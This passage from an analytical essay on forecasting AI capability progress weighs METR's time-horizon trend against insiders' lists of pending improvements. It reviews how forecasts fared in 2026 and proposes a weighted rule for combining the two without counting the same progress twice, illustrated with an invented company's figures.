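Companies were also said to be botching their largest training runs, so that doing them properly would bring a burst of progress. Greenblatt thought they would always botch them to some extent, because a company gets only one or a few attempts at its largest scale, often on a new cluster of chips, and moves on to a larger scale by the time it has learned to train well. He also argued that fixing the errors should multiply effective compute by at most about four, which is half a year of progress. If errors were wasting more than three-quarters of the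 compute in a large run, the company could do better by training at a quarter of the scale until it had solved the problems. Entry D on the invented list, correcting the errors in the last pretraining run, is one such fix, and the company probably had a similar one the year before.

The last argument concerned OpenAI's rumoured method for checking proofs. Greenblatt doubted that better proof checking would help much with software, where a model can usually run tests. He also noted that Google DeepMind had done about as well as OpenAI at the same Mathematical Olympiad, probably without that method, so the whole field must have been close to gold-medal standard already. If a competitor gets the same result without a secret advance, the advance cannot have been worth much more than whatever the competitor did instead.

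One reader instead objected to the trend itself, pointing out that METR's record is noisy, covers only about two years if the uncertain early models are left out, and doesn't measure what most people care about. Moore's law and the cost of solar panels have much longer records. The same reader thought a slowdown by 2027 more likely than a speed-up, so this objection doesn't support forecasting a jump. It does suggest giving less weight to the trend and, if the list is good, more to the list.

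### How the argument fared in 2026

Greenblatt at first expected AI progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025. He thought companies had already taken some of the easiest gains from reinforcement learning, and that part of 2025's progress had come from letting models spend more money on each task. By spring he expected progress in 2026 to be a good deal faster than in 2025, and he had almost doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from 15% to just under 30% (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 2026).

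Some of his reasons were results he had already observed. Three or more new models in a row had beaten his expectations, and he had seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, provided the results were easy to check. His other reasons could go on a list of pending improvements. He expected companies to increase training compute substantially, mostly for pretraining, and he had found that better scaffolding helped more on very large tasks than he had thought. So within about six months, he too had departed from the trend, partly because of pending improvements, but he now had evidence that progress was beating his forecasts, and he expected training compute to grow faster.

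He underestimated how much AI would help researchers. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), from early April, estimated that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of research and better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of progress. He forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the whole year, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up either. METR later estimated a roughly twofold speed-up, caused mostly by AI. That estimate is uncertain but far above his forecast.

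It is harder to establish whether any list predicted this than whether progress was fast in 2026. Someone who forecast a fast year because of better environments would have been right about the pace, but no public evidence shows that environments caused it. The evidence for Greenblatt's own reasons is only a little better. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. For Claude Mythos, Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had used about 10²⁷ calculations in training. *Over eight months of progress in two* compares that guess with Epoch AI's long-run trend and finds it roughly normal for the industry, though possibly high for Anthropic.

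A forecaster can know which kinds of improvement will continue and still misjudge how fast they will arrive. In March 2025, Todd named four drivers of AI progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing time to answer, and scaffolding that lets them work as agents. He argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. But his estimates of where the trend would lead by the end of 2026 were too low.

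The scenario *AI 2027* came closer than any of these lists, because it made AI's contribution to AI research the main cause of acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimate that this contribution is five months ahead of the scenario, so the scenario had the right cause but dated it slightly late. Its authors were less confident in that date by August 2026, when their newer model gave such a speed-up a very small probability.

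Anthropic may have foreseen more than outsiders did. METR's description of the data it saw, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes the company's forecasts of a future model's metrics, but those forecasts are not public. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. An amended filing on 10 November said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The company had apparently departed from the old trend partly because of knowledge that the public cannot examine.

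No public list gave both a size and a date for the speed-up. Greenblatt's claim that ordinary fixes only sustain the trend has held up, but anyone who used it to predict ordinary progress in 2026 guessed too low. Unlike repaired graders or a memory tool, AI assistance changes how quickly researchers produce every other fix. Insiders who are asked only for pending fixes may not mention it.

### What would justify a different forecast

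An unusually large list is one good reason to forecast more progress than the trend implies. The forecaster should measure the list's size by its total expected gains, reduced for failure and overlap in the same way each year. The number of entries is a misleading measure, since a company that doubles its staff will probably have more projects under way even if each one achieves less. The forecaster should also question a similar number of insiders each time, because a larger panel will name more fixes. If one entry accounts for most of the excess, the forecaster should check whether it resembles past fixes that disappointed or is a new kind of improvement, as longer reasoning was in 2024.

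The pace can also change because researchers produce fixes faster, even if the list looks the same on any given day. Suppose the invented company usually ships 12 fixes a year, each worth a quarter of a doubling, for a total of 3 doublings. With better AI tools it ships 18. If the fixes are as valuable as before, the gain rises to 4.5 doublings and the 8-hour horizon becomes 181 hours. If researchers use up the easy ideas sooner and the average fix is worth only a fifth of a doubling, the gain is 3.6 doublings and the horizon becomes 97 hours. The number of fixes shipped each quarter, their measured gains, and the time from first experiment to release would be better evidence of a changed rate than a survey in which staff say they feel more productive.

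A higher rate may not last. Cotra argues that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a single rise in productivity would speed up progress only temporarily. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

A temporary change in growth rate can have a lasting effect. *METR Time Horizons* considers what would follow if the rapid growth of 2024 and 2025 was an exception and the time horizon went back to doubling every seven months. Over two years, doubling every 3.5 months produces 6.9 doublings, while doubling every seven months produces 3.4. The extra 3.4 or so doublings make the horizon roughly ten times as long, and that difference remains after growth slows. A forecaster who decides that a fast period is over should lower the slope of the forecast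 but still start from the latest measurement.

The other good reason to depart from the trend is a change in inputs such as compute, money or staff. Greenblatt guessed that effective compute grows about 16-fold a year, of which training compute contributes about 3.5-fold. On those rough figures, if the invented company's training compute grew sevenfold next year, effective compute would grow by an extra factor of two. This equals a quarter of a year of ordinary progress and would raise the forecast by 0.75 doublings, from 64 hours to 108. If training compute stopped growing, the forecast would fall by about 1.4 doublings, to 25 hours. Algorithms that work best at large scale would probably contribute less too, so 25 hours may be too high.

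Growth in inputs justifies departing from the trend only if the growth rate changes. A company that plans to use 3.5 times as much compute next year is on trend, even though it is spending far more money. Inputs may also be a better place than lists of ideas to look for rare, large breaks from the trend. One reader noted that both of the breakthroughs Greenblatt cites depended on hardware. AlexNet moved neural networks onto graphics chips, and large-scale pretraining became possible when companies paid to link thousands of those chips together. Hardware can also slow progress. In spring 2026, Redwood Research saw early signs that memory chip production was becoming a constraint.

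### Counting the same progress twice

The simplest mistake is to add the list's gains to the trend's. The invented list gives 1.86 doublings after the cuts for failure and overlap, and the trend gives 3, for a total of 4.86 doublings, or 232 hours. Adding them would make sense only if the company had kept up its past pace without repairing graders, adding long tasks or correcting training errors, and were only now starting to do these things.

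How much of the list is already in the trend depends on where the trend begins. The invented company's forecast is 26 hours with the 7-month doubling time from the longer record, and 64 hours with the 4-month doubling time from recent years. If companies turned to reinforcement learning at about the time the pace changed, and most of the list consists of further reinforcement learning improvements, then a forecaster who started with 26 hours could fairly use the list as an argument for moving up towards 64, since it suggests that the recent conditions will last. But a forecaster who started with 64 hours has already counted those improvements. One commenter argued, about AI in general, that the recent 4-month doubling time was probably the result of companies taking the easy gains from reinforcement learning, so more gains of that kind would continue the fast trend and not speed it up again.

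It is also easy to count AI's help with research twice. Suppose AI will make the invented company's progress next year 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Multiplying the trend's 3 doublings by 1.7 gives 5.1 doublings, or 274 hours. But the company's researchers were already using AI during the two years from which the forecaster estimated the trend, so the trend already includes some of that help. If AI made progress 1.3 times as fast in those years, the correct multiplier is 1.7/1.3, or about 1.3, and the forecast is 3.9 doublings, or 121 hours.

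Greenblatt gave a similar warning about his own forecasts. He had always expected AI progress to speed up as AI came closer to automating research, and his previous dates allowed for this. When he learned that AI was further along than he had thought, he could move the dates earlier, but adding the same speed-up again would have been a mistake. A forecaster can make the same mistake with insiders' dates. If an engineer expects to ship a fix in four months because AI will write most of the code, multiplying the list's total by AI's speed-up counts that help twice.

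### A rule for combining the two

A forecaster can avoid most of this double counting by using only the difference between this year's list and a usual one:

forecast = T + k × (L − L₀)

T is the gain the trend implies, L is this year's list after the cuts, and L₀ is the average of past lists after the same cuts, all measured in doublings. The weight k is the share of the difference between L and L₀ that the forecaster expects to show up in actual progress. The forecast is just the trend when k is 0, and adds the whole difference to T when k is 1.

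The invented company's past lists accounted for 60% of its usual 3 doublings, so L₀ is 1.8. This year's list totals 1.86, which is 0.06 higher. The forecaster counts half of that difference, because insiders misjudge gains and some panels are more thorough than others. The forecast is 3 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 3.03 doublings, or about 65 hours, one hour more than the trend alone gives. The table shows how other lists would change the forecast.

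| Total of this year's list | Difference from the usual 1.8 | Forecast with k = 0.5 | Forecast with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pending improvements) | −1.8 | 34 hours | 18 hours |
| 0.8 | −1.0 | 45 hours | 32 hours |
| 1.86 | +0.06 | 65 hours | 67 hours |
| 2.8 | +1.0 | 91 hours | 128 hours |

A list of improvements worth 0.8 doublings is a reason to forecast less progress than usual, even though the expected improvements are real and insiders may be enthusiastic about every one of them.

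The earlier conversion, which divided the list's total by 0.6, gives the same information much more weight. Each extra doubling on the list adds 1.67 doublings to the forecast, equivalent to a k of 1.67. For the list worth 2.8 doublings, the forecast becomes 203 hours instead of 91. Dividing would be reasonable if large lists reliably came with equally large numbers of surprises, but nobody has shown that they do.

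With enough past lists, the forecaster could estimate k instead of choosing it. The best value is the slope of a line fitted through past years, with the list's difference from its average on one axis and the trend forecast's error on the other:

k = r × (standard deviation of the trend's errors) / (standard deviation of the lists)

Here r is the correlation between the two. If both standard deviations are 1 doubling and r is 0.5, then k is 0.5. The formula also confirms an implication of the complaint about METR's short record. When the trend is less reliable, the first standard deviation is larger and the list deserves more weight, as long as the list is still correlated with what happens.

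Even a list this informative leaves most of the uncertainty. The standard deviation of the combined forecast is √(1 − r²) times the trend's, which here is 0.87 doublings instead of 1. For the list worth 2.8 doublings, the 80% range runs from 42 to 195 hours, and the trend's forecast of 64 hours is well inside that range.

When a company has few past lists, the forecaster should use a smaller k, because the average of a few lists is a poor estimate of what is usual. With n past lists, the forecaster can multiply k by n/(n + 1). With two lists, a k of 0.5 becomes 1/3, and the forecast for the large list falls from 91 hours to 81. With no past lists, the forecaster can't tell whether this year's list is unusual, so k should be zero. The forecaster may still depart from the trend if an input or the rate of producing fixes has changed, but should then remove from the list any entry that depends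 on that change. A larger training run, for example, should be counted only once, either in the adjusted trend or on the list.

There is almost no real evidence about k, but the eight-hour case gives one rough value. By August 2025 the seven-month trend implied a horizon of 1 hour 42 minutes, so the hoped-for eight hours was 2.2 doublings above it. GPT-5 came out 0.4 doublings above the trend on METR's original tasks and 1.1 above it on the expanded collection, which is between a fifth and a half of the difference. ryan_greenblatt had only found eight hours plausible. A central forecast would have been lower, so GPT-5 would have covered a larger share of the difference. The case therefore gives no reason to think that a k of one half is badly wrong, though a single case is weak evidence.

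In the invented year, the horizon rose to 100 hours. The rule's forecast of 65 hours was 0.6 doublings too low, almost the same error as the trend's. A different k would hardly have helped, because the list was only slightly larger than usual.
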